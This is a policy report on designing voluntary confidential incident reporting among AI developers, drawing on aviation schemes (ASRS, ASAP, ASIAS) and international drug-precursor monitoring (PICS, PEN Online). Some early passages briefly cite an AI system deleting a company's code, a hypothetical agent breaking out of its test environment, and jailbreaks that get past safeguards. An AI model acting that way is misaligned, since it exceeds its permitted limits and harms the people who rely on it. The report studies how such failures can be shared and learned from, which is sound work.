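# Voluntary Confidential Incident Reporting Among AI Developers: Lessons from Other Sectors and Design Choices

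## What is confidential incident reporting, and why might AI developers need it?

In confidential incident reporting, people or companies tell a trusted organisation about something that went wrong, or nearly did, and the organisation shares the lesson without identifying who reported it. Several industries with dangerous machinery or vulnerable customers run such schemes. The best known, in American aviation, grew out of a crash that happened a few weeks after pilots at another airline had narrowly avoided a similar one.

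On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines Flight 514, a Boeing 727 diverted to Dulles airport near Washington, descended through cloud and hit a mountain about 25 nautical miles short of the runway, killing all 92 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, concluded that the plane crashed because the crew decided to descend too early after a misunderstanding between pilots and controllers. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), the controller cleared the flight for its approach 44 miles out without giving a minimum altitude. The captain took this to mean that he could descend immediately to 1,800 feet. The approach chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for that stretch, but only in its overhead view. The side view showed 1,800 feet at a point six miles out and nothing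 beyond it, according to *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328*, an account by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator.

In October a United crew had made the same descent and landed safely, according to NASA ASRS's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996), a newsletter from the reporting system that NASA has run since the crash. The captain had looked at the side view, seen 1,800 feet and gone down to it. The crew realised only after landing that they had been that low about 25 nautical miles from Dulles. United had started a programme that January in which pilots could report safety problems without giving their names, and it promised not to punish anyone over what it learned.

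United sent all its crews a notice reminding them that "cleared for approach" generally left them on their own. It also contacted the FAA's staff in the Dulles tower, and its representative came away believing that controllers would in future withhold this clearance until a flight was about 30 nautical miles out. (Flight 514 was cleared at 44 miles.) But United made no recommendation to the FAA as a whole, because several of its pilots had read the chart correctly when asked and it saw no need. According to NASA ASRS, aviation also had no accepted way for one airline to pass such a warning to the others.

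The FAA also had relevant information. In December 1970 it had cautioned its controllers in an internal notice that pilots and controllers seemed to misunderstand each other about altitudes in approach clearances. It cancelled the notice the following June. Witnesses told the NTSB that people who knew of other unsafe conditions did not report them to the FAA or the airlines because they feared punishment.

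A shared scheme might have brought this information together. No one can know whether that would have saved Flight 514, since a national warning could have been read and forgotten like any other notice. But United had only one report to judge from, so the October descent looked like one crew's mistake.

An AI developer can be in a similar position. Suppose its testers discover a jailbreak, a way of wording a request that gets past a model's safeguards. The same wording may well work on a competitor's model, and the competitor may not know. The comparison is imperfect because every airline flying into Dulles used the same airspace and procedures, whereas AI models differ, so one developer may learn very little from another's failure. How often failures carry over from one model to another is hard to measure while each developer keeps its failures to itself.

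### Kinds of event and kinds of report

An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or acted outside its permitted limits. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) mentions a case in which an AI system accidentally deleted all of a company's code. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. In the paper's example, an AI system makes a political deepfake for a user, but social media platforms take it down before it spreads. A flaw is a weakness that could lead to an incident, whether or not it has yet, such as a jailbreak that a developer's own testers find before anyone has misused it.

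Wei and Heim, by contrast, count near misses as incidents, and they found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Suppose an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself, with tools) breaks out of its test environment and harms nobody. By the definition above, this is an incident because the agent acted outside its permitted limits. If an incident requires harm, it is at most a near miss, and a company that would rather not report it has a reason to prefer that definition. Carmakers have done something similar. Wei and Heim note that when American rules left it unclear which documents about safety defects carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that the faults were safety-related, and one of them later issued a recall for those same faults.

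Incident reporting is mandatory when a law requires it, as the EU's AI Act does for "serious incidents". Otherwise it is voluntary, even if the members of a scheme have promised each other to report.

Reporting systems also differ in who knows the reporter's identity. In public reporting, anyone can see who sent the report. In confidential reporting, the receiving body (the organisation that takes in and analyses the reports) knows but does not tell others. In anonymous reporting, nobody knows. Anonymity may seem safest for the reporter, but Wei and Heim point out that anonymous reports may be less reliable and can be difficult or impossible to follow up. This could matter a good deal for AI, because a first report may describe what a model did without explaining why.

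### Sharing, reporting and response

In its May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, distinguishes several activities that discussions of AI incidents tend to conflate.

The Forum uses "information sharing" to mean the continuing exchange of findings, threat intelligence and lessons among developers, researchers and governments. Information flows in all directions, and no particular event is needed to trigger the exchange. Incident reporting is formal, one-way notice to a government authority after an event that meets defined criteria, and it is usually required by law. Incident response is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it, often under time pressure. The affected developer's own technical, legal and security teams do most of this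 work.

A voluntary confidential scheme among developers combines incident reporting with information sharing. As in incident reporting, a company writes an account of a particular event after it happens and sends it to a receiving body. As in information sharing, no law compels companies to take part, and those that contribute also receive the lessons. The developer remains responsible for incident response. A receiving body can warn other companies that an agent has misbehaved, but it can't switch the agent off.

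The Frontier Model Forum argues that near misses and other early warnings generally belong in voluntary channels, and that companies will share less if mandatory rules are too broad. Its members have an obvious interest in keeping near misses out of regulators' files, but its view matches common practice elsewhere. Wei and Heim found that near-miss schemes in the other industries they reviewed tend to be voluntary, and that there is a consensus against punishing people for reporting their own near misses. They also say that near-miss reporting could be mandatory, and common practice doesn't show that this would fail.

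### Seven design choices

Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, both now at the research organisation RAND, studied reporting systems in nine American industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, and identified seven dimensions on which anyone designing such a system must make a choice. United's 1974 programme illustrates each one in practice.

| Dimension | Options | United's programme, 1974 |
|---|---|---|
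| Policy goal | Learning, or accountability for harm | Learning |
| Who submits and who receives | Users, victims, third parties, employees, companies, governments | Pilots reported to their employer |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety |
| How far the risk has materialised | Hazard, hazardous situation, near miss, harm | Any incident or suggestion with a bearing on safety |
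| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Anonymous if the pilot wished |
| Action after a report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Internal investigation, a notice to crews, contact with the Dulles tower |

In the fourth row, a hazard is a condition or capability in a system that could cause harm, and a hazardous situation is a hazard that is exposed to the outside world. For example, a model with a dangerous capability is a hazard while it is in the laboratory and becomes a hazardous situation once the developer releases it to the public. Both are flaws as defined above.

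Whether a scheme is meant for learning or accountability constrains most of the other design choices. A scheme meant for learning needs frank reports from the same people whom a scheme meant for accountability would penalise. Wei and Heim find that systems which try to do both are rare, and they suggest building separate ones. The scheme's purpose also determines which body should receive the reports, because an agency with no power to punish can more easily win reporters' trust, while a regulator can more easily ensure that action follows.

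Designers of AI schemes have often skipped these questions. Wei and Heim reviewed 30 articles on AI incident reporting and found that 21 did not discuss whether reporters would be anonymous, 18 did not discuss whether reporting would be mandatory, and only three covered all seven dimensions.

Their framework needs some adapting to fit a scheme among developers. It mostly concerns reports to institutions that oversee AI, so it largely leaves out sharing between companies. It also concentrates on safety and rights, and sets aside security incidents, in which an outsider exploits a weakness in the system. Developers can't set those aside so easily, because a jailbreak is a security matter by this definition, and also a safety matter if it gets a model to help with a weapon. This overlap complicates sharing, since telling others about a safety hazard helps everyone learn, but the details of an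 unpatched weakness may help an attacker.

### Individuals who report and companies that report

The Dulles case involved two kinds of reporter, the pilots and their airline. The pilots reported to United, and United then had to decide what to tell the FAA. The pilots spoke up because the programme protected them well enough. Reporting from United to the FAA mostly failed, and the pilots' protection had no bearing on that step.

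Pilots and engineers worry about their jobs and reputations, while companies worry about lawsuits, regulators and competitors. According to Wei and Heim, fear of being identified is a main reason individuals stay silent, and it persists even in fully anonymous schemes. A promise that nobody will lose their job does little to reassure a company worried about lawsuits, and a rule that keeps the company's report out of court doesn't protect an engineer whose manager didn't want her to write it. Companies can also protect themselves by keeping fewer records, which individuals mostly can't do. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms that fear litigation sometimes do this on purpose.

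Keeping the reporter anonymous is also a different problem for AI developers than for individuals. A pilot can remain anonymous among many thousands, but if there are only half a dozen developers, one may identify itself just by describing its model. There is little research on anonymity for companies that must report, and most of the mandatory systems that Wei and Heim examined did not offer it. Much of what researchers know about protecting reporters comes from individuals, such as pilots and nurses, so those lessons need checking before anyone applies them to companies.

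A scheme could take reports from both companies and their employees. An engineer may know of a failure that her company has decided not to report, and a company can assemble evidence that no single employee has seen. Aviation provides a modest example of the benefit of a second channel. Wei and Heim describe a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife in which air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the FAA's database and added detail to another 7% that had come from elsewhere.

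### What databases built from press reports miss

The two main public records of AI incidents are the AI Incident Database and the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, explain that members of the public send in media reports and editors check and classify them. By September 2023, the AI Incident Database held 2,813 reports about 547 separate incidents. Dixon and Frase call this sort of reporting invaluable but insufficient. It can capture incidents that developers are unwilling to disclose, but only if a journalist has heard about them.

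That condition excludes many incidents. A database of press reports in November 1974 would probably have contained nothing about the Dulles approach, because the United flight had landed safely. Flaws are even harder to see from outside. People can notice an incident by its effects, but they find a flaw that has not yet hurt anyone only if they look for it, by deliberately attacking the system or formally testing what the model can do. Developers do much of this work, often before the public has access to the model.

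In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm, and less than 1% did major harm. Nobody knows whether AI failures follow a similar pattern, and Wei and Heim make the comparison only hypothetically. If the pattern is even roughly similar, the press sees only a small and unrepresentative share of AI failures.

Even when newspapers cover an incident, the article seldom explains the cause. To learn from a failure, another developer would want to know which version of the model was running, what instructions it had, which safeguards were on and what the logs recorded. The company that ran the system has most of this information, but companies have so far had little part in the incident databases. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society.

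Developers also hear complaints that go nowhere else. In a European Commission poll, again cited by Wei and Heim, 81% of consumers who had reported a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. Most AI developers currently both make their models and provide them to users, so much of what users notice about a failing model probably goes to the developer's own support staff.

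## How does aviation collect reports that could get the reporter punished?

On 30 April 1975, five months after Flight 514 hit the mountain, the FAA started a voluntary programme for reporting aviation safety problems. A pilot who reports flying too low may be admitting to a violation, and the FAA can fine pilots or suspend the certificates they need to fly. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA, the FAA recognised that its enforcement role would discourage people from using the programme. So it asked NASA, which does aviation research and can't punish pilots, to receive the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976.

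The FAA helps pay for ASRS but has agreed not to ask for the original reports. NASA reads them, removes the names and passes on the safety information.

### One report's passage through NASA

In the summer of 2025, an airline captain wrote to ASRS about a landing at New York's LaGuardia Airport. About ten seconds before he touched down, a departing flight had crossed his runway, and he complained that controllers had given no guidance about it. He added that runway warning lights did not seem to be working. "Please do something," he wrote. CBS News' *Pilots at LaGuardia have complained about close calls and air traffic control* (2026) quoted the report the following March, after a fatal collision between a regional jet and a fire truck at LaGuardia.

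A captain in his position spends about half an hour filling in a form, nearly always online. An identification strip at the top has the reporter's name and contact details. NASA date-stamps the strip and later returns it to the reporter as a receipt.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, whose figures run to December 2023, two analysts screen each report within five working days. The staff includes experienced pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics. The analysts look for anything urgent and decide which reports need closer study. They also combine reports about the same event, such as a captain's and a first officer's accounts of one landing, into a single record.

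An analyst may then telephone the reporter about anything unclear on the form. After the analysis, NASA returns the identification strip to the reporter without keeping a copy, deletes the identifying details and destroys the original report.

ASRS reports are therefore confidential at first and become anonymous once the strip has gone. While NASA holds the strip, it can ask the reporter questions, which avoids much of the difficulty that Wei and Heim see in following up anonymous reports. After that, nobody can contact the captain again, even if a later report makes his more interesting. NASA receives more than 100,000 reports a year, so it can often hope that somebody else will describe the same hazard. Losing contact with reporters would be a bigger problem for a scheme that received 50 reports a year.

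De-identified reports keep much of their original detail. The captain's published report still names the airport and describes the lights, because a warning about an unnamed runway would not be useful. NASA also removed the make and model of the aircraft until 1995, according to the FAA, but now leaves them in.

### Alerts, newsletter and database

NASA can't order anyone to fix a hazard. When a report describes one that someone should fix, NASA sends an alert, without names, to an organisation with the authority to act. Urgent matters go out as Alert Bulletins and less urgent ones as For Your Information notices. NASA also discusses some of these hazards in a monthly teleconference with the FAA and others.

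One notice in 2023 concerned a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait, which was shown with different directions on the pilots' and controllers' charts. The FAA confirmed the discrepancy and said it should have the charts corrected by 5 October. Other alerts turn out to involve smaller problems than they first suggested. After a notice about ramp procedures at Charlotte airport, the airport concluded that a ramp controller had given one crew the wrong instructions.

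Reports also reach people who cannot fix the problem but might run into it. Since 1979, NASA has published *CALLBACK*, a newsletter with excerpts from reports and lessons for other crews. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), people typically read it more than 1.5 million times a year.

Reports can take months to appear in the public database, according to CBS News, and less than 20% enter it, according to FAA's *Business Rules*, a page of notes on the data. NASA keeps a broad classification of the rest.

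The ASRS database provides limited evidence. CBS News found at least 122 reports of ground conflicts and runway incursions at LaGuardia since 2000, but that count can't show whether the airport became more dangerous. The FAA warns against using ASRS to measure trends because people choose whether to report, and many don't. NASA also doesn't investigate reports unless it is preparing an alert, so errors can go unnoticed. Flight recorders show that even senior pilots misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence.

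### What the FAA gives up, and what it keeps

The FAA's current circular, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), promises reporters that the FAA will not seek reports from NASA and that NASA will not hand over a report or anything else that might identify the people involved. Section 91.25 of the federal aviation regulations, which has the same title, forbids the FAA from using a report, or information derived from it, in any enforcement action.

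This protection does not cover accidents or criminal offences. NASA tells people not to report either to ASRS. If someone does, NASA forwards the report with the reporter's name attached. Accident reports go to the NTSB and the FAA, and reports of crimes go to the Department of Justice and the FAA.

The FAA may also learn of a violation in some other way, for instance from a controller who saw the aircraft in the wrong place. It can then investigate and formally find that the pilot broke the rules. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if all of these conditions hold:

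- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person lacked the qualifications or competence for the job.
- No FAA enforcement action has found the person in violation during the five years before the event.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or within 10 days of when they became aware of it or should have.

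The returned strip is the pilot's proof of having filed a report with NASA. Filing doesn't erase the violation, though, and after a formal finding the pilot can lose this protection from punishment for the next five years.

The ban on using reports and the waiver of penalties help people in different situations. If nobody else noticed the mistake, the ban keeps a pilot from creating a case against himself by reporting it to NASA. If somebody did notice, the waiver gives him a reason to report quickly. The FAA acknowledges that some people report mainly to reduce their own culpability, though it thinks this is becoming less common. NASA can still learn from their reports where the trouble was, even if the reports are self-serving.

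The ban is a binding regulation, but the waiver is FAA policy, set out in a circular that has no force of law. The FAA states that nobody has breached the confidentiality of ASRS while NASA has run it. A new scheme could copy the legal wording but would not have that record.

### How much NASA receives, and from whom

In its 2025 *Supporting Statement*, NASA estimated that ASRS would receive 126,000 reports a year, the upper end of its expected range. It put the contract for processing them at about $3 million a year, nearly all of it for labour. That comes to roughly $24 a report.

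Most reports never lead to an alert. In February 2026 NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, about one for every 246 reports. By April it had issued more than 8,150 alerts in 50 years, from over 2.3 million reports. NASA's analysts have to read every report to find the few that lead to an alert.

Most ASRS reports now come from people who have already told their employer, although ASRS is usually described as a place where a pilot can confide in NASA instead of the airline. Of the 126,000 reports in the estimate, airlines forward 107,100, or 85%, from their own internal reporting systems, and people send the other 18,900 or so directly to NASA.

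### Reporting to the airline with the regulator in the room

Many of these employees report through an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), which an airline or other aviation company sets up by agreement with the FAA. The employees' union usually signs the agreement too, though it doesn't have to. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), a committee reviews the reports. It has one member from management, one from the union if there is one, and an FAA inspector.

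Unlike ASRS, ASAP therefore involves the regulator. Employees can accept this because the committee decides what will happen to them before anyone starts a disciplinary case. If the committee accepts a report, the FAA takes no action against the employee, and the airline can't use the report for discipline. The committee may require retraining or counselling, which should stay out of the employee's personnel file. An employee who fails to complete it loses the protection.

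The committee works by consensus, which means that every member must find a decision acceptable, even if some don't think it's the best one. If they can't agree on a report that involves an apparent violation, the FAA member decides whether to accept it, so the union can take part in the discussion but can't block the decision. Since 2018, federal law has presumed that a voluntary ASAP report qualifies, although the committee can still exclude it after review.

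The grounds for exclusion include deliberate and reckless violations. If a report appears to involve crime, drugs, alcohol or intentional falsification, the FAA can use the whole report as evidence and the airline can use it for discipline. If the conduct was reckless but involved none of these, the FAA member passes on only basic facts, such as the date, the flight number and the apparent violation, and the FAA must build its case without the report.

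ASAP is more lenient than ASRS about late reports. It does not reject a report for being late if that report is the only evidence of the event, which makes sense because the FAA would not otherwise have known about it.

The committee has less power over the airline than over the employee. It can recommend that the airline change a procedure or manual, but the airline may refuse, in which case the programme's manager records why. If a report reveals a violation by the airline, the FAA may deal with it under a separate programme for companies that disclose their own violations. Any party can leave an ASAP at any time, for any reason, so the programme lasts only as long as they all trust it.

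Smaller operators can hire an outside organisation to run the programme. One of these, the Air Charter Safety Foundation, received 2,079 reports about 1,458 events in 2025, according to its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*. The total had fallen, which the foundation sees as an encouraging sign of safer flying, but it also plans to watch whether people are tiring of reporting.

### Pooling the airlines' data

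United's internal programme did not get its warning to TWA, and an ASAP alone would not have either. The FAA and the industry launched Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) in October 2007 to find problems that no single airline can see in its own records.

Seven airlines joined ASIAS at the start. More than 220 operators now take part, including private and helicopter operators, according to ASIAS's *About*. They send their data to MITRE, a not-for-profit that runs research centres for the US government. NBAA, the business aviation trade association, says the FAA pays for the work.

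The ASIAS pool contains ASAP and ASRS reports, flight recorder readings, and radar and weather data. Each company still owns what it submits, and other members cannot look at it directly. ASIAS allows the data to be used only to find and reduce safety problems across the whole system, not to punish anyone. A board of government and industry members authorises its analyses. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the FAA added an order protecting certain safety information that industry groups share.

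Since 2010 ASIAS has also given airlines benchmarks, which compare an airline's own figures with an anonymous combined figure for the others. United had no such comparison in October 1974. Suppose an airline's crews get a ground-proximity warning on 6 of every 10,000 approaches to some airport. If the combined figure is 2, the airline should look at its own training, but if it is also 6, the problem is more likely to be the approach itself.

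ASIAS can also check a pilot's account against other records, whereas ASRS mostly has to rely on the account alone. In 2015 ASIAS members agreed to let it combine data from the same flight, so analysts can compare the written report with the flight recorder data and the radar track. ASIAS says this made possible a 2021 study of faults in the radio signals that guide aircraft to a runway. The FAA then issued a safety alert about the faults.

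The analysis can be slow to change anything. At Denver, a redesigned approach to one runway came into use in 2022, after a decade of work on the risk of mid-air collisions. But in 2014 an industry and government safety team adopted its first measures based entirely on ASIAS data, without an accident or incident prompting them.

Some of the exchange happens in person at meetings called InfoShare, where people from airlines and government describe problems they have seen. ASIAS analysts then search the pooled data for signs of the same problems at other airlines.

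### The closest match for AI developers

ASIAS most resembles what AI developers would need. Its members, which include competing companies, give sensitive records of their own failures to an outside body that neither competes with them nor regulates them, and they get something useful in return. In 2012 the US health department, with MITRE's help, used ASIAS as the model for a partnership in which private insurers and public agencies pool data to detect fraud.

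ASRS is the more famous model. NASA runs a similar system for railways and notes that health care, firefighting, construction and cybersecurity have built their own. But ASRS's reporters are individuals, according to NASA's filing, and there are many of them. Airline and air-taxi pilots alone sent 4,695 reports in February 2026.

NASA can publish the type of aircraft because many airlines fly the same type, but naming an AI model would identify its developer. De-identification would therefore remove more useful information from AI reports. If the receiving body takes out everything that might identify the model, other developers may not be able to tell whether the failure applies to their own models.

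ASRS can also offer pilots relief from a penalty, because the FAA can impose one. That incentive is unavailable where no regulator would punish an AI developer for a near miss. ASRS would be a better model for a channel that takes reports from AI companies' employees, because there are far more employees than companies.

ASIAS is also an imperfect template for AI developers. Airlines have flight recorders that measure the same things, such as altitude and speed, while AI developers haven't agreed on what counts as an incident. Benchmarks also reveal more about each company when the group is small. If only two companies take part, each can work out the other's exact figure from its own figure and a simple average. With seven, a company can work out the average of the other six, which may be enough for an informed guess about one of them. ASIAS began with seven airlines, but it didn't issue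 benchmarks until three years later.

ASIAS could also draw on reports that airlines were already collecting. The FAA had published rules for ASAPs by 2002, five years before ASIAS began. An AI developer whose engineers don't write down their failures, or don't feel safe doing so, would have little to share.

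## How does chemical precursor monitoring link reports from many countries?

Unlike ASIAS analysts, who search many airlines' records for hazards that nobody is trying to hide, authorities that monitor precursors, the starting materials for illegal drugs, look for buyers who try to avoid notice. A trafficking group can spread its orders over several countries, so customs officers in each country see only one odd shipment and have no reason to connect it with the others.

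Many of these chemicals have legitimate uses, so instead of banning them, governments monitor the trade and tell each other what they find. Much of this information goes through systems run by the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), an independent body in Vienna that monitors how governments carry out the UN drug treaties. In March 2012 INCB launched the Precursors Incident Communication System (PICS), a secure website on which national authorities report seizures and suspicious shipments to each other.

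### Who may join PICS, and what they report

In its brochure for prospective users, INCB describes PICS as a free service for regulators and law enforcement agencies. INCB has invited every government to nominate users. Officers can request an account through the national authority responsible for precursors, or by emailing INCB their name, agency and contact details.

Suppose customs officers at an airport find a suspicious parcel of chemicals. One of them describes it in PICS and can attach photographs, shipping documents and other files. PICS automatically emails users who have asked for alerts about that kind of incident. An investigator in another country can then search for similar earlier incidents. Each user's security level determines how much detail they can see, so an agency can learn that a seizure took place without seeing everything about it.

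PICS covers seizures, shipments that authorities stopped in transit, and illegal laboratories and their equipment. It also covers diversion, the movement of a chemical from legal trade into illegal hands, and attempts at diversion. INCB calls all of these "incidents", although a shipment stopped in time is a near miss by the definition used earlier. Most of the information comes from governments, but some comes from international organisations and the media.

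According to INCB's *Precursors, Chemicals and Equipment Frequently Used in the Illicit Manufacture* (2025), PICS had more than 700 active users from 325 agencies in 130 countries and territories on 1 November 2024. Users had reported over 4,800 incidents since PICS launched, including more than 500 in the previous 12 months. Over 230 of that year's incidents occurred at airports and at mail and parcel facilities, and more than 85 in illegal laboratories.

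Five hundred incidents a year is about one and a half per agency. NASA's ASRS receives more than five hundred reports in two days. But a small number matters less in PICS than it would in aviation, because two detailed records can be enough to reveal a link.

### Six seizures with similar containers

In 2017 and 2018, authorities made six seizures of the same precursor chemical, totalling almost 22,000 litres. Each could have involved a separate group of traffickers. According to INCB's *Precursors and Chemicals Frequently Used in the Illicit Manufacture of Narcotic Drugs* (2021), authorities used PICS in 2020 to identify suspected links between the six, based on similar jerry cans with similar labels.

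Similar jerry cans are weak evidence that seizures are linked, since unconnected buyers can get the same model from the same shop. Similar labels on similar cans are better evidence, and the same combination in six places is better still. INCB described the links only as suspected, but they gave investigators a reason to treat the seizures as one case.

Linking reports helps with what the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) calls backtracking. Investigators start with a seizure or suspicious shipment and work backwards to find where the chemicals left legal trade, who sold them and who ordered them. The paperwork from one seizure may be missing or forged, while a box from another still carries a supplier's name. If the two seizures are connected, investigators can use the name as a lead in both cases. In October 2024, 60 countries and territories began a three-month operation in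 which they used backtracking to trace suspicious shipments and seizures of two precursors.

The discovery came at least a year after the last of the six seizures, and it relied on details that PICS had kept. If PICS had deleted descriptions of packaging as quickly as NASA destroys its original reports, nobody could have made the comparison in 2020.

According to INCB, users have often linked cases by noticing the same methods, companies or people in more than one record, which they can do because they can read the details. Statistical or cryptographic matching can expose less information, but it is more complicated than having two officers look at photographs of the same label.

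PICS can be this open partly because the sensitive details mostly concern suspects. A customs agency that reports a seizure has done its job well, so it has little reason to hide its name, unlike a pilot who reports his own mistake to ASRS. PICS is therefore a useful example of how to link reports, but a much less useful one of how to protect people who report on themselves.

### Chemicals that are on no list

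The main treaty on precursors, the 1988 UN drug trafficking convention, lists controlled chemicals in two tables. The tables contained 51 chemicals after the latest additions, in December 2024. PICS users can also report chemicals in neither table, and most of their reports are about those chemicals.

In the year to November 2024, users reported 147 different substances, of which only 18 were under international control. Another 38 were on INCB's watch list of chemicals outside the tables, and 76 were on neither. If PICS had accepted reports only about controlled substances, it would have missed nearly nine-tenths of the substances reported.

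Traffickers have helped create this gap. When governments control one chemical, manufacturers can switch to a closely related one, and some of these substitutes are made only to get around the controls. The treaty tables change more slowly. In March 2024, the UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs voted to add 18 chemicals, 16 of which had no known legitimate use, but the decision didn't take effect until 3 December.

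Reports about unlisted chemicals can shorten the delay. INCB says that PICS has given early warning of new chemicals that the Commission later controlled. In 2024 INCB also used information from PICS, together with governments' annual returns, to extend its watch list. INCB's *Supporting Governments' efforts to prevent chemicals and equipment from being diverted* explains that only governments can consult the list, though INCB also intends it to help the relevant industries. If the list were public, traffickers could use it to see which substitutes the authorities had already noticed.

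Even with an open scope, officers may not recognise what they find. INCB suggests that authorities report few precursors of the newest drugs partly because most countries don't control these chemicals, and partly because officials may not know about them or be able to identify them. A chemical's absence from PICS is therefore weak evidence that nobody is using it.

AI developers would face a similar choice about which reports to accept. A fixed list of reportable failures would be easier to apply, but it would probably omit failures that the people who wrote it had not foreseen. A developer that found a new kind of jailbreak might then have nowhere to report it.

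### Notice before a shipment leaves

PICS deals with suspicions and with goods that authorities have already found. INCB also runs Pre-Export Notification Online (PEN Online), which lets governments tell each other about exports of controlled precursors before the goods leave. A newer system, PEN Online Light, does the same for chemicals that are not under international control.

| | PICS | PEN Online | PEN Online Light |
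|---|---|---|---|
| Launched | March 2012 | March 2006 | October 2022 |
| What authorities share | Seizures, suspicious shipments and other incidents | Planned exports of controlled precursors | Planned exports of other chemicals that drug makers use |
| Duty to share | None | Notice is compulsory if the importing country has formally asked for it | None |
| Who has access | Regulators and law enforcement agencies | National authorities responsible for precursors | Those authorities and other agencies that regulate the chemicals |
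| Activity to 1 November 2024 | Over 500 incidents in a year | About 34,400 notices in a year | Almost 1,700 notices in two years |

The exporting country enters the details of a planned shipment in PEN Online. The importing country can then check that the order is genuine, ask the exporter's authorities a question through the system, or object. By November 2024, 122 governments had formally requested this notice under the 1988 convention, which makes it compulsory. The convention doesn't require anyone to use PEN Online, but 169 countries and territories had access to it and 145 were using it almost daily. According to UN News (2026), governments monitored over 34,000 planned shipments through PEN Online in 2025, so traffic has stayed at about the same level.

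Officials need to know roughly how much of a chemical a country normally uses to judge whether an order is suspiciously large. INCB therefore asks governments to estimate their legitimate annual need for certain precursors, and 185 have given at least one estimate. In the year to November 2024, several planned shipments took a country's planned imports close to or above its estimate, and INCB asked the authorities to explain. However, some estimates are more than ten years old, and some governments give estimates far above what they actually import, which makes a large order look normal.

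PEN Online has had some clear successes. In March 2025, authorities used it to stop three tons of a precursor of the opioid fentanyl, according to the UN Information Service's *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (2026). The chemical had come under international control only three months earlier. The UN estimates that traffickers could have made 1.4 to 3.3 tons of fentanyl from the shipment, though the buyers may have found another supplier.

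Advance notice of a shipment doesn't always prevent diversion. In the year to November 2024, INCB identified a suspicious shipment of one ton of precursors that an exporting country had announced through PEN Online, and believes traffickers diverted it. INCB also complains that not all the registered authorities in Africa look at the notices other countries send them. In slides from July 2025, it reported that recipients had viewed 85% of notices since the launch.

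Importing countries objected to 8% of the notices, or roughly 2,750, in the year to November 2024. Most of these objections were administrative, and most of the shipments later went ahead because nobody found evidence of a crime. According to INCB, the usual reason for an objection in 2020 was a missing import authorisation number. Counting objections in PEN Online would therefore greatly overstate the number of attempted diversions.

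PEN Online Light is smaller than the compulsory system because it relies on governments to volunteer notices. By November 2024, only 15 exporting governments had sent any, to 66 importing countries and territories. The recipients objected to about 13% of them, a higher share than in the compulsory system. Some of the voluntary exchange depends on compulsory national rules. In May 2024, China added 24 chemicals to its list of those that need a letter of non-objection before export to certain destinations. It then asked INCB to include them in PEN Online Light so that importing governments could receive notice.

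### What governments report when they have to

Governments that have joined the 1988 convention must also report details of seizures and diversion methods to INCB each year on form D. This allows a rough comparison between compulsory and voluntary reporting by the same governments to the same body.

Many states submit their compulsory reports late or not at all. INCB had received 81 forms for 2023 by the deadline of 30 June 2024, although 191 states belonged to the convention. By November it had received 115. Twenty-six states had sent no form for at least ten years.

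INCB also asks governments for figures on their legal trade in precursors, which they may provide voluntarily and in confidence. By November 2024, 109 governments had provided these figures, while 63 had reported seizures of controlled chemicals on the compulsory form. In its earlier report, INCB said the voluntary trade data usually came from more governments and were more complete than the compulsory seizure data.

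This doesn't show that making a report voluntary increases reporting. A country that seized nothing has no seizures to report, while nearly every country trades in some of these chemicals. Trade figures are also less embarrassing than evidence that controls have failed. But a legal duty hasn't been enough to produce the reports.

Speed and detail may be a better argument for the voluntary channel. Russia, for example, left its seizures of certain precursors off the form for 2023 but reported them through PICS, where it included details such as labels. A form that arrives months after the end of the year can help INCB describe a trend, but it is less useful to an investigator who wants to know what a package from last week looked like.

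### Refused orders and one busy agency

INCB seldom receives good information about prevented diversions. On the form for 2023, only nine governments reported stopped shipments, and most of these seem to have been stopped for administrative reasons. INCB knew of other shipments that authorities had stopped because of evidence of possible diversion, but governments had not reported them.

An order that a company refuses is even harder to detect, because there is no shipment to stop or seize. INCB can usually learn of the refusal only if the company tells its government and the government passes the information on. Missing this information is a serious loss, because a buyer refused by one supplier can try another the next day, and the refusal may be the earliest sign that the buyer exists.

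The reports that do arrive can also give a misleading picture of how much trafficking has grown. In the year to November 2024, PICS users reported 130 incidents involving equipment, such as machines for pressing tablets, about nine times the 14 reported the year before. But a single agency, US Customs and Border Protection, sent 109 of the 130 reports, all about tablet machines and pill presses it had intercepted at borders. The remaining 21 were only seven more than the previous year's total.

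INCB attributes the increase mainly to the American reports. It also warns that seizures in general reflect how hard the authorities are looking as well as how much traffickers are moving. PICS reports, for instance, fell in the first half of 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. A developer that joined an AI reporting scheme and reported diligently could distort the totals in the same way and might look more dangerous than competitors that reported nothing.

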